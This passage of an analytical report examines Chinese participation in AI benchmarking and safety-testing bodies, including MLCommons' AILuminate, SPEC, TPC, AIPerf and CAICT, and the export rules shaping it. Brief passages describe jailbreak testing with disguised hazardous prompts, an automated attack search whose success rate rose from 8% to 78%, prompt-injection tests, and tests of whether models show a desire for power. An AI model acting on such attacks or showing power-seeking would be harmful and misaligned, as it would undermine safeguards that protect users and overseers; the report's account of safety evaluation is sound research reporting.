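The list shows that MLCommons considered at least one Chinese model important enough to include. It probably tested others too. MLCommons says it chose systems of significant public interest, and a Chinese-language test of 15 chatbots in 2025 would be strange without any from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Neither company is on the opt-out list. But the names are secret, so it is unknown how many of the 15 systems were Chinese or which grades they received. The trial is therefore not evidence that Chinese chatbots are safe, or that they are less safe than American ones.

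The reference system may also have been partly Chinese. Alibaba publishes several Qwen models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that handle Chinese well. One of them could easily have been among the two best small models in the trial, though this is a guess.

A company could be among the 15 without having cooperated. In the 2024 English trial, Vidgen and colleagues graded 13 open models from 11 providers, also without naming them, and ran them all through Together AI, an American cloud company.

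Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the initial AILuminate v1.0 results because of public interest. For each language, MLCommons also gave priority to one developer from the country with the most speakers of that language, such as Mistral for French. For Chinese, this rule would eventually have given priority to a company from China, but the paper doesn't name one, and it is unclear whether MLCommons applied the rule in the trial.

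A company that gets priority under this rule does not get a vote on the hazards, the prompts or the evaluators. Companies that sponsored the work could also choose to have their systems included, but no Chinese sponsor is known.

### Singapore's role in the Chinese version

MLCommons put the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit in Singapore, in charge of the Chinese-language work. The foundation is linked to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates media and promotes the digital industry there. The foundation's main product is AI Verify, software tools that companies can use to check their AI systems against principles such as those of the EU, the OECD and Singapore.

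The two organisations first signed a memorandum of intent to develop safety benchmarks together. In December 2024, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) described the foundation as an international partner in designing v1.0. Ghosh and colleagues say it was leading the effort to include the Chinese language and to encourage companies in the Asia-Pacific region to use the benchmark.

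Singapore was a practical choice because many people there speak Chinese, its government has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and American companies were already working with the foundation. MLCommons could get help with the language without recruiting a partner in mainland China. But Singapore has its own laws and customs, so a team there can write fluent prompts and still miss slang, scams or sensitive subjects that a tester in Shanghai would think of immediately.

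For Hindi, MLCommons hired Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation based in India, which worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. The prompts were meant to make up for the main suppliers' reliance on machine translation and limited knowledge of Indian culture. For African languages, MLCommons turned to Masakhane, a network of African researchers. There is no record of a similar project with an organisation in mainland China.

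The most plausible way a Chinese developer could have influenced the work is indirectly, through membership in the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's early members reportedly included the Chinese AI company SenseTime. But many members have nothing to do with AILuminate, and there is no sign that SenseTime worked on the Chinese version. It is unclear which other Chinese companies have belonged to the foundation.

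### The Chinese version and the newer tests by late 2026

When MLCommons launched AILuminate v1.0, it promised French, Chinese and Hindi versions for early 2025. It released the French version in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. The Chinese version was still unfinished in mid-2026. At that time, MLCommons described AILuminate on its website as a safety test in English, French and Chinese, but stated on the same page that support for Chinese was in development. It offered public results only for English and French.

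Most likely, the Chinese test works, but MLCommons doesn't yet trust it enough to publish grades with names attached. The very high reference rates in the trial would be a good reason for caution. There is no sign that official results in Chinese had appeared by December 2026.

AILuminate had meanwhile expanded to include several tests, among them one for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. The test measures how a model answers ordinary hazardous prompts, then repeats them in disguised form and records how much worse the model does. MLCommons released a draft in English, for text alone and for text with images, and tested only models with open weights. It again did not name them, so some may have been Chinese. Versions with Chinese and Hindi attacks were in preparation.

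PRISM Eval, a French company whose software automatically searches for prompts that get past a model's defences, produced an early study for this work. In one preliminary experiment, its attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. No Chinese company is known to have worked on the jailbreak test.

Another workstream is developing a reliability standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the workstream is responsible for the standard's design principles, publications and demonstrations. There is no sign of Chinese involvement here either, but there is less public information about who takes part than there is for the original benchmark.

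The record is better for the multimodal work, which tests how chatbots respond to text and images together. An innocent question such as "Should I drink this?" becomes dangerous when the picture shows a bottle of bleach. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 such prompts. The team writes them for each culture instead of translating them from English, and native speakers check them. The team also adapts the hazard categories to each region, which would partly answer the criticism that the original standard was too American.

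People from Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead this project. Their partners include the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, two universities in Seoul, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, South Korea's AI Safety Institute, and IMDA with the AI Verify Foundation. None of the named partners is from mainland China, although the project focuses on Asia and the Pacific. MLCommons says the early research covers Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages, which may include Chinese.

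## Other benchmarking bodies and China's own benchmarks

Some Chinese companies still take part in American benchmarking bodies other than MLCommons. Alibaba was no longer a member of MLCommons by January 2026, but it submitted database results to the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), another American consortium, in June and August 2026. The server maker xFusion, whose last known MLPerf speed result dates from November 2023, tested a server for SPEC in July 2026. Neither test needs an AI accelerator, so both cases fit the view that chip controls caused most of the fall in Chinese MLPerf submissions.

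China also has its own AI benchmarks, for speed and for safety. Several began while Chinese companies were still active in MLPerf, and some of the institutions behind them also belong to the American consortia.

### SPEC's machine-learning committee

In April 2019, Inspur announced at its partner forum in Shanghai that SPEC had set up a machine learning committee, with Inspur as chair and Intel as secretary general. Inspur (2019) listed 12 members, including Alibaba, AMD, IBM, Nvidia and two universities.

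The committee does not seem to have released a benchmark in the seven years since. SPEC also gives a later founding date for the committee than Inspur does. SPEC (2022) announced its formation in March 2022, while SPEC's *Machine Learning Committee* page gives the year as 2021. Inspur was one of the seven members in 2022, but Alibaba was not a member. The first committee may have lapsed and restarted, but this is a guess.

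The planned benchmark, SPEC ML, would time a whole machine-learning job, including data preparation. In about 2024 the committee's chair, Kang, wrote in *The State of AI/ML Benchmarking* that it was still "premature to discuss the specifics". SPEC does not give Kang's employer, so it is unclear whether Inspur kept the chair. In mid-2026 SPEC was still describing the benchmark in the future tense and inviting companies to help. MLPerf's success may partly explain the slow progress, since engineers from Inspur, Intel and Nvidia were already working on MLPerf.

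Inspur's server business, now IEIT Systems, has achieved more through its work on SPEC's processor tests. SPEC (2026) released its CPU 2026 suite in May and named 11 companies on the committee that developed it. IEIT was the only one from mainland China. The committee considered more than 70 applications and chose 38, which it turned into 52 tests. IEIT said in a statement SPEC published with the release that it had helped select the workloads, validate the suite and write the rules. Every company that took part had a reason to praise its own role, but a seat on the committee gave IEIT a kind of influence that Chinese companies seem to have lacked at MLPerf.

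IEIT's seat is also a little surprising, because the company has been on the Entity List since March 2025. The exemption SPEC won for listed companies covers only the server efficiency test developed in its separate International Standards Group, and the processor suite belongs to a different group. SPEC may have concluded that the restrictions did not apply to the suite because it draws heavily on open-source programs, but no official explanation is known.

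The efficiency test also gave SPEC a strong reason to keep its Chinese members, which included 12 companies in 2025. China's national standardisation institute uses the test, as do regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States. If Chinese manufacturers had no longer been able to license the test or help develop it, China would have had good reason to write its own.

At least seven mainland Chinese companies were on SPEC's membership list in August 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, the chip designer Haiguang, H3C, IEIT, xFusion and the telecommunications company ZTE. Any company that pays the fees and accepts the rules can join SPEC's Open Systems Group, which covers most of its server benchmarks.

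Chinese companies also still submit results. In July 2026, two months after the release of CPU 2026, xFusion ran the benchmark's integer tests on a server with Intel processors (SPEC, 2026). The tests' programs include a chess engine and a database, and the server ran 344 copies of each program at once. xFusion could test a processor that Intel had been selling since 2025, but a Chinese server maker could not do the same with Nvidia's newest accelerators.

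### TPC and Inspur Cloud's result

TPC has tested database systems since the late 1980s and added an AI benchmark, TPCx-AI, in 2021. The benchmark covers ten ordinary business uses of machine learning, such as forecasting sales, transcribing customers' calls and detecting fraud. For each one, the system has to prepare the data, train a model and apply it to new data. A fast accelerator helps with only part of this, so the result depends much more on storage, networking and database software than an MLPerf score does.

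The score is in AI use cases per minute (AIUCpm) at a stated scale factor, which is roughly the size of the test data in gigabytes. Inspur Cloud's *Executive Summary InspurCloud Data-Cloud*, dated 25 May 2025, reports 8,990.07 AIUCpm at scale factor 3,000. Inspur Cloud, a sister company of IEIT, used 20 servers with 40 AMD processors and no AI accelerators, at a total price of $610,450.

Four times go into the score:

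| Part of the test | Inspur Cloud's time |
|---|---|
| Loading the data | 1,908 seconds |
| Training a model (mean of the ten use cases) | 468 seconds |
| Applying a trained model (mean of the ten use cases) | 49 seconds |
| One use case when 20 streams of work run at once | 37 seconds |

The two means are geometric, which limits the effect of very slow cases. Inspur Cloud's training times ranged from 50 seconds to well over two hours, so an ordinary average would have depended mostly on the longest. Dell Technologies' *Interpreting TPCx-AI Benchmark Results* explains that TPC did not want any single scenario to dominate, since few customers need all the scenarios. The geometric mean of the four times in the table is about 200 seconds. Multiplying the scale factor of 3,000 by ten use cases and 60 seconds, then dividing by 200, gives about 9,000.

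Inspur Cloud ranks first at this scale factor, where it has the only result. TPC (2026) discourages comparisons between different data sizes, so the score is little help in judging how Inspur Cloud would do against Dell or Lenovo. By September 2026, TPC listed only nine results for the current version of the benchmark: three each from Dell and Lenovo, two from HPE and one from Inspur Cloud. TPC credits ten companies with the work on the specification, including Lenovo but none from mainland China.

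At least six of the 23 full members on TPC's *Who We Are* page in January 2026 were from mainland China: Alibaba, Huawei, IEIT, Inspur Cloud and the database companies Timecho and Transwarp. TPC lists Huawei and IEIT like any other full members, although both are on the Entity List. Not every American consortium, therefore, has adopted MLCommons' restrictions on such companies, though TPC may have unpublished rules about their access.

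Chinese cloud companies are among the most active submitters to TPC's database tests. TPC-DS measures how quickly a system answers complicated business questions from a very large database. The three results that TPC (2026) listed for its current version in mid-November were all Chinese, two from Alibaba and one from Tencent. Tencent's August result, on 100 terabytes of data, was almost five times as fast as the one Alibaba submitted 15 days later. Alibaba also submitted two of the ten latest results that TPC (2026) listed in September for TPC-H, an older test of the same type. That list also included results from Dell and HPE.

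An official TPC result can help Alibaba and Tencent sell their database services around the world. The results also advertise software the companies developed themselves, whereas Inspur's MLPerf titles depended on Nvidia's chips.

### AIPerf, from operations to tokens

AIPerf, first published in 2020, is the longest-running Chinese speed ranking for AI. Its founders are Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chen Wenguang of Tsinghua University, Pavan Balaji of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and Torsten Hoefler, who works in Zurich.

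The original benchmark was for supercomputers. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) objected in *AIPerf* that MLPerf's fixed-size tasks suit small systems better than very large ones, and that its separate score for each task makes machines hard to rank. They wanted a single score and a task that would grow with the machine.

The benchmark uses automated machine learning, in which a computer searches for a better neural network by itself. The search begins with ResNet-50, which MLPerf also used. A server adds a block of layers to the network, trains the new version, records its accuracy and uses the record to decide what to try next. Each server works on its own candidates, so a machine with twice as many servers tries roughly twice as many networks. The benchmark calculates how many arithmetic operations this work requires in theory and divides by the time taken to give a score in operations per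 second.

Ren and colleagues ran the benchmark on systems of very different sizes. The smallest, four servers with 32 of Nvidia's small T4 accelerators, reached 56.1 trillion operations a second. The largest, 512 servers with 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, reached 194.5 quadrillion. It had eight times as many chips as the largest Ascend entry in MLPerf that July.

Systems are easy to rank by operations per second, but that measure, like images per second, is a worse guide to useful work than MLPerf's time to a target accuracy. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that MLPerf's approach is more accurate for particular applications, but they accepted lower accuracy because they wanted a simple list like the one that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers.

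The 2026 edition of AIPerf, which the organisers released in Beijing on 15 November, instead ranks companies that sell access to AI models. Zhao (2026) reports in *2026人工智能算力国际排行榜AIPerf发布* that Zhai Jidong of Tsinghua explained that the Chinese industry now cares less about raw computing power than about tokens, the units in which these companies sell a model's output. Customers need to know which supplier delivers them quickly and reliably.

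The organisers sent every supplier the same prompts for the same model in the same period. They used servers in several regions and kept measuring over time, because a service may perform unusually well or badly in a single test. Three separate rankings cover delay (including the wait for the first token), the rate at which tokens then arrive, and the number of functions available to customers, such as having the model call other software or answer in a fixed format.

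| Place | Token delay | Token throughput | Completeness of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPIO | Kingsoft Cloud | PPIO |
| 2 | China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud | SCNet | SCNet |
| 3 | Kingsoft Cloud | Moli Fangzhou | Paratera |
| 4 | China Mobile's Mobile Cloud | Mobile Cloud | Moli Fangzhou |
| 5 | Tencent Cloud | Qiniu Cloud | Kingsoft Cloud |

Kingsoft Cloud is the only company in all three lists. Zhao gives the order without the scores, so the gaps between the companies may be large or trivial. The third ranking is the weakest evidence of quality, because the organisers judged functions from the suppliers' official documentation, which can include functions that work badly.

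All the companies in the table are Chinese, despite the ranking's international founders and title. It is unclear whether the organisers tested any foreign suppliers. The rankings also contain no information about the chips behind each service, so they can't be used to compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. This may suit suppliers that prefer not to disclose which chips they use.

### Other Chinese speed benchmarks

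BenchCouncil, an organisation led mainly by Chinese researchers, published several AI rankings in 2020. For one of them, *HPC AI500*, it collected training times for image recognition from papers and technical reports and labelled the data "unverified". Fujitsu came first and Google second. Tencent, the only Chinese company among the nine entries, came fourth. The ranking was closer to a literature survey than to an MLPerf round, since nobody had to submit or defend results. BenchCouncil is not known to have updated these lists since 2020.

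In June 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, released version 3.0 of AISHPerf, its set of benchmarks for AI hardware and software. According to Science and Technology Daily's *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026), one of the new tests measures how well AI agents diagnose faults in computing clusters. Engineers drew its 103 cases from nearly ten billion maintenance records belonging to the Chinese company Infinigence, which helped build the test.

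The cases involve six kinds of chip, five of them Chinese: Huawei's Ascend and products from Biren, Iluvatar, MetaX and Moore Threads. Each has its own drivers and communication software, so a repair that works on one may fail on another. Chinese data centres have this problem because they now use many different domestic chips, and MLPerf has no test for it. The cases test the agent and not the chip, so a buyer could not use them to find out whether Biren's newest product is faster than Huawei's.

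### CAICT's safety tests

CAICT also runs the most regular safety tests of Chinese models. It began them in April 2024, eight months before MLCommons released AILuminate v1.0. CAICT works with an industry alliance that encourages companies to take part. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has followed the tests in the newsletter ChinAI. In mid-2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT had been publishing new results every quarter.

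The topics change from one round to the next. The first round was broad and included tests of whether models showed a desire for power or hostility to humanity. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images, using attacks such as prompt injection, where a tester hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Its May 2025 update covered only hallucination, or making things up. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all 15 models in the hallucination results CAICT later summarised had rates above 10%.

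In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of how safely 15 models write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and "controllable" for one. These figures come from ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. All three companies release models for anyone to download, so their inclusion doesn't show that they cooperated with CAICT.

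CAICT usually does not say which company got which score, and it is not known to have explained why. It relies on companies to volunteer for its evaluation rounds, and few would do so if a bad score might be published under their name. Officials may also want to avoid publicly embarrassing leading Chinese developers. CAICT did name DeepSeek-R1 when it and the financial technology company Ant Group reported that 6% of the model's reasoning traces touched on sensitive categories. But it did not name another Chinese reasoning model when it found that the model's harmful output had risen by 200% under attack.

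The anonymity makes the tests much less useful to outsiders. A customer who reads that two of 15 models are high-risk cannot avoid those two, and a researcher cannot check the finding. Developers also feel less pressure, unless CAICT shows them their results privately and regulators follow up.

This may be changing. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a first batch of tests, planned for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results. Some of the tests go well beyond chatbots, covering AI smartphones, platforms for developing models and the use of agents in automated safety testing. The range is broad partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It is unclear what results CAICT has published from this batch. Certificates would at least let successful companies identify themselves, though readers would still not learn which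 companies had failed or not taken part.

Two other Chinese safety benchmarks have not kept up as well with new models. SuperCLUE, a private testing group, launched SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023 and last added models in January 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, a test of whether a model's answers agree with human values, in November 2023 and last updated it that December. The dates of the last updates come from Ding's check in mid-2025, so either project may have resumed since. SuperCLUE was still updating its other benchmarks almost every week.

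### Replacement or addition

The Chinese benchmarks differ from MLCommons most in who checks the results.

| Body | Foreign participation | Are companies named? | Who checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons (MLPerf) | Open, with limits for companies on the Entity List | Yes | Competing submitters |
| SPEC | Open | Yes | Committees of member companies |
| TPC | Open | Yes | An independent auditor or a review board |
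| AIPerf | Two of four founders work abroad, but no foreign company is known to be ranked | Yes, for the top five | The organisers |
| CAICT's safety tests | The 2026 call was for Chinese companies | Rarely | CAICT |

MLPerf lets companies inspect and challenge a rival's result, but neither AIPerf nor CAICT is known to do so. Readers therefore have to trust CAICT's results. AIPerf has less need for such a review because its organisers take the measurements themselves and anyone with an account can repeat them.

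These benchmarks appear to run alongside the international ones rather than replace them. AIPerf appeared in 2020, when Alibaba, Inspur and Tencent were all submitting to MLPerf. Several of the researchers behind it worked at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which entered MLPerf with Peking University in 2021. CAICT, Tsinghua and the China Electronics Standardization Institute are also paying associates of SPEC, which suggests they are not trying to cut China off from foreign benchmarks.

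The case for replacement is stronger in safety, although the word is not quite right because no Chinese developer is known to have worked on MLCommons's AILuminate. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes a growing Chinese network of evaluators, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, that is developing in parallel with the institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. A Chinese developer can now get a safety assessment in Chinese, from a body close to its regulators, without dealing with MLCommons. Ding suggested in 2025 that Chinese companies might come to rely on international safety benchmarks if the domestic ones lapsed, but CAICT's has not lapsed.

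No benchmark has clearly replaced MLPerf for AI chips. AIPerf now ranks services, and CAICT's newest hardware tests grade software agents. Neither is known to publish speeds that competitors have checked for named Chinese chips, like those MLPerf published for Biren in September 2022.

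## Why benchmarking bodies took in Chinese firms more readily than safety policy bodies

Chinese companies probably joined benchmarking bodies more readily because a good speed score helps sell hardware, while a safety body offers them much less. Open admission rules and export law also mattered, but neither explains the whole pattern.

Seven of MLCommons' 42 founding organisations came from mainland China, and SPEC and TPC still have Chinese members. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that works on safety, had only American members in 2024. But it is unclear whether any Chinese company has ever applied to join the Forum, so the lack of Chinese members is not evidence that it refused any.

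### How the Frontier Model Forum chooses its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Others may have joined since. Like MLCommons, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) business association, but it is much more selective about its members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must prove it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record of safety work, including publicly acknowledging that such models pose risks, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supporting outside research, and running a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

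None of these conditions mentions nationality. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A developer can therefore be some months behind the leaders and still meet this condition. DeepSeek very probably met it in January 2025, because its R1 model was better at mathematics and programming than the models that had been in wide use for a year.

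The safety conditions would have been harder for DeepSeek to meet, since it does not appear to have published such guidelines when it released R1. The Beijing developer Zhipu was a more plausible candidate because it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks.

The Forum also has more discretion than MLCommons over whom it admits. MLCommons lists board approval as a requirement only for some non-paying observer members, such as individuals and very small organisations. The Forum has to judge whether each applicant's evidence is good enough. Existing members probably make the final decision, since the founding companies planned an executive board to lead the organisation. If so, a Chinese applicant would need the consent of its American competitors.

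Six members are also too few to support a strong conclusion. One in six of MLCommons' founding organisations was Chinese. If each of the six members had the same chance of being Chinese, there would still be no Chinese company on the list about a third of the time. This estimate is rough because the four founders chose one another.

Other policy forums have included Chinese participants. The Partnership on AI admitted Baidu in 2018, and high-level figures from China's AI community took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). So the contrast holds for the Forum and for AILuminate, but not for every AI policy organisation.

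### Six explanations and what they predict

| Possible reason | What one would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Benchmarking bodies admit anyone | Chinese companies in every group with an open rule |
| Benchmarking bodies exchange results for publication, while safety bodies exchange confidential information about risks | Chinese companies in groups whose work becomes public, and few in groups that keep secrets |
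| Sellers need comparable scores | Participation by companies with a product to sell, for as long as they can sell it |
| Benchmarking bodies began before relations between the United States and China worsened | Chinese members in older bodies and few in newer ones |
| Export law is kinder to benchmarking | A large difference between companies on the Entity List and other Chinese companies |
| Chinese companies have little interest in safety bodies | Few applications, and absence even from groups that anyone can join |

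Several of these could be true at once. An open rule lets companies in, for example, but they still need a reason to come.

### Comparing groups inside MLCommons

MLCommons applied the same open membership rule to its speed and safety work. As many as six Chinese companies took part in a single round of the speed benchmarks, but none is publicly known to have joined the safety group. The open rule alone therefore can't explain the difference.

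The storage benchmark resembles AILuminate even more closely. In 2025 MLCommons set no access requirement for either working group. Both projects were also new. The first storage results came out in September 2023, a month before MLCommons announced the safety group. Yet at least four Chinese companies reportedly took part in the storage benchmark over the next two years, so neither the admission rule nor the founding date can explain why Chinese companies took part in one and not the other.

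A weakness of this comparison is that a storage company can run a test, submit the result and advertise it, while taking part in AILuminate mostly means helping to write the test, which is slower work with a less obvious reward. Chinese companies do not seem to have helped much with writing the speed benchmarks either, at least after Baidu's early contributions.

Timing may still explain part of the gap. The known lists of submitters to the main speed rounds contain no confirmed Chinese company after 2023, so the safety group doesn't look unusual compared with the speed rounds of the same years. But the two absences probably have different causes. Server makers left the speed rounds largely because they could no longer buy and sell the newest American chips, which aren't needed to write hazardous prompts or judge a chatbot's answers.

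Worsening relations could have discouraged both kinds of work more generally. Managers at Chinese companies may have become wary of sending engineers to any American consortium, particularly one that might change its rules for them again. This wariness would be hard to detect from outside.

Some evidence counts against a general retreat by Chinese firms. Huawei rejoined MLCommons in the second half of 2024, well after the chip controls. The Department of Justice notice that recorded the withdrawal of Alibaba and Nettrix also recorded the withdrawal of 11 companies from other countries, including the chip designers SambaNova and Tenstorrent and the network equipment maker Juniper. Four of the 11 had been members for well under two years. With so much ordinary turnover, a single Chinese departure is weak evidence of political pressure.

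For organisations outside MLCommons, it is very hard to separate the effect of when they were founded from the effect of what they work on. SPEC and TPC date from the 1980s, while the Forum began nine months after the first chip controls. Few organisations worked on the safety of frontier models before 2023, so there is hardly any older safety body to compare with the Forum.

### What the export rules exempt

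The US Export Administration Regulations apply to certain goods, software and technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sharing technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, or lets the colleague read controlled source code, has released it. This may require a licence, depending on the technology and the recipient, so a working group's weekly call can raise the same legal questions as a shipment.

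Published information is exempt. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines information as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a public website. MLPerf's results and reference code meet this test once MLCommons has posted them, but submitters' entries do not meet it during the confidential review a month earlier.

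The exemption also covers some unpublished work submitted for publication, including papers sent to co-authors or journal reviewers, material sent to researchers doing fundamental research, and submissions to open conferences. An MLPerf review resembles a journal's in some ways, but the reviewers are competing companies, so MLCommons would take a risk by relying on this provision.

Some information is outside the rules because it isn't legally "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use a product. A score of 50,000 images a second is unlikely to count as technology, since nobody can build or operate the machine from that number alone. The code and settings that produced the score are more likely to count.

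The remaining exemption, for standards work, is the one that matters most for a consortium. The regulations define a standard broadly, as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and related processes, "for common and repeated use". Developing a standard, revising it and checking whether products conform to it are all covered. The exemption has two conditions:

- The standard must be published or intended for publication.
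- The technology or software must be fairly low-level. It must be absent from the government's main control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, apart from some exceptions for encryption and space technology.

### How standards work became exempt

The exemption grew out of Huawei's listing. The United States put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, and standards bodies that had Huawei as a member had to work out what American companies could still tell it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) addressed their questions that August. The bureau rescinded it in June 2020, when a new rule allowed companies to release some low-level technology to Huawei within standards organisations.

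A September 2022 rule extended the permission to most other listed companies. Since July 2024, the regulations have not applied to material that meets the conditions, no matter who receives it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) cited national security as the reason for this last step. American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed companies took part. One commenter expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. The bureau concluded that losing American leadership in standards was far more dangerous than releasing some low-level technology. It also feared that foreign organisations would write "their own indigenous benchmarks" and that American companies would have to meet them or lose sales. "Benchmarks" here probably means technical requirements in general, but the argument also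 applies to speed tests.

### Whether benchmarking qualifies

The regulations do not mention benchmarking. MLPerf's rules do resemble a standard as the regulations define it, because many companies use them repeatedly to test products and MLCommons publishes them. A plausible reading is that different parts of the work get different treatment:

| What a company on the Entity List might receive | Likely treatment |
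|---|---|
| Published results and code | Exempt |
| An unpublished speed score | Probably exempt, because a score alone isn't technology |
| A draft of rules that MLCommons intends to publish | Probably exempt as standards work |
| A competitor's unpublished code for a new AI chip | Uncertain, and risky without a licence |
| Unpublished design details of an advanced AI chip | Licence required |

According to SPEC, an earlier exemption defined "standard" so strictly that its server efficiency test counted as restricted technology. SPEC lobbied for a change and set up a separate group for the exempt work, which suggests that its lawyers did not think all benchmarks clearly qualified for the exemption.

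The exemption SPEC won depends on an ISO standard, which MLPerf lacks. The 2024 text requires only a standard that is published or intended for publication, so MLPerf has had a better claim to an exemption since July 2024.

Yet MLCommons tightened its own restrictions on listed members in the same year that the government relaxed the law. One possible reason is that the standards exemption covers only low-level technology. MLPerf submitters bring the newest AI chips, and the exemption doesn't lift the stricter controls on technology for advanced chips.

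Convenience may be another reason. Commenters told the bureau that standards organisations lacked the resources of large companies, and that they would have to isolate their exempt work and monitor communications among members. MLCommons could avoid much of this by keeping listed companies out of closed groups. OIF, an industry forum that writes specifications for optical networks, has a similar policy, under which confidential sessions, such as tests of whether companies' products work together, may be closed to companies on the Entity List.

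### What membership means for a listed company

The Entity List rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in 2024, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an item subject to the regulations when a listed company is a party to the transaction. It does not mention joining an association, so Huawei could become a member of MLCommons, pay its fee and read everything public. An American member might still need a licence to show Huawei unpublished code.

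The bureau also explained that information available only to paying members can count as published if anyone interested could pay to join and members are free to share it. This gives a consortium a legal reason to keep its membership open. Open membership doesn't help with MLPerf's review, because participants have to keep the material confidential.

Export law does not seem to be the main reason Chinese companies took part more in speed work than in safety work, because companies not on an export-control list would then have joined the safety group. Alibaba and Baidu have no known listing, and AILuminate lists no authors from either company. Even Huawei, which is listed, could probably have joined. MLCommons lets listed members take part in "Open Initiatives", and a working group with no access requirement would seem to be one, although MLCommons does not define the term there.

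The law better explains the difference between benchmarking bodies and a body like the Forum. Drafting a public safety test could well count as standards work, but a private warning about a newly discovered attack probably could not, because it isn't part of developing a standard. One organisation complained to the bureau that it was missing urgent information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities because such exchanges fell outside the definition. The 2024 rule still ties the exemption to a standard. Some warnings about AI models would not count as technology, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing them with a listed company.

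### What companies gain and what they must reveal

Chinese companies that submitted to MLPerf accepted a confidential review as well as the publication of results, but the confidentiality lasted only about a month.

Safety bodies may have to keep secrets for much longer than benchmarking bodies do. If a developer finds a prompt that gets several companies' chatbots to give usable instructions for making a pathogen, publishing it would help attackers, so the developer has to trust the companies it tells. American developers might fear that a Chinese member would pass such information to its government, and Chinese developers might fear the same of American members. The Forum's members reportedly agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which would make them more careful about whom they admit.

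This explanation fits AILuminate less well. The official prompts and the evaluators are secret, but the hazard definitions are public. A Chinese company could have helped improve the definitions, or check whether the Chinese prompts sounded natural, without learning any secrets.

The need for comparable scores explains Chinese firms' participation better than any other single reason. The server makers submitted results regularly while they had competitive machines to sell, and two later entered the storage benchmark, where they still had a product to compare. Alibaba and Tencent publish database results with TPC for the same reason. DeepSeek, which sells no hardware, is not known to have joined MLCommons.

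A chatbot developer gains less from AILuminate than a server maker does from MLPerf, because the AILuminate grade matters mainly to Western customers and regulators and can turn out badly. A server maker can withdraw a poor MLPerf entry, and a middling score does little harm to its reputation, whereas a safety grade of Poor could end up in a newspaper headline.

One difficulty with this explanation is that Alibaba had more to gain from AILuminate than most American developers, whose customers already trusted them. Alibaba sells its models and cloud services abroad, where a good safety grade might reassure customers who are nervous about Chinese AI. It may have doubted that an American consortium's grade would change many minds, or it may have seen too little demand for the grades.

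### Whether Chinese developers were interested

Chinese experts and institutes have shown considerable interest in AI safety, so indifference in China as a whole is a poor explanation. In February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its leading experts include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues regard the association's leading experts as genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks.

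CnAISDA is a network of institutions rather than developers. Its members include Tsinghua University, government-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China in international discussions. It does not appear to test models itself, though members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do.

In China, academics and state-linked institutes do much of the international work on safety, which may help explain why Chinese companies are hard to find in foreign safety bodies. A developer such as Alibaba may see little reason to send its own staff, especially when a domestic institute already handles the subject and has better connections to the government. The American approach gives developers a large role, so the Forum is made up of companies, and MLCommons recruited ten companies for its first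 safety group.

Singer and colleagues argue that the Chinese government probably supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth. Chinese companies would have noticed this. They face strong pressure to release competitive models and much less to join foreign committees on catastrophic risk.

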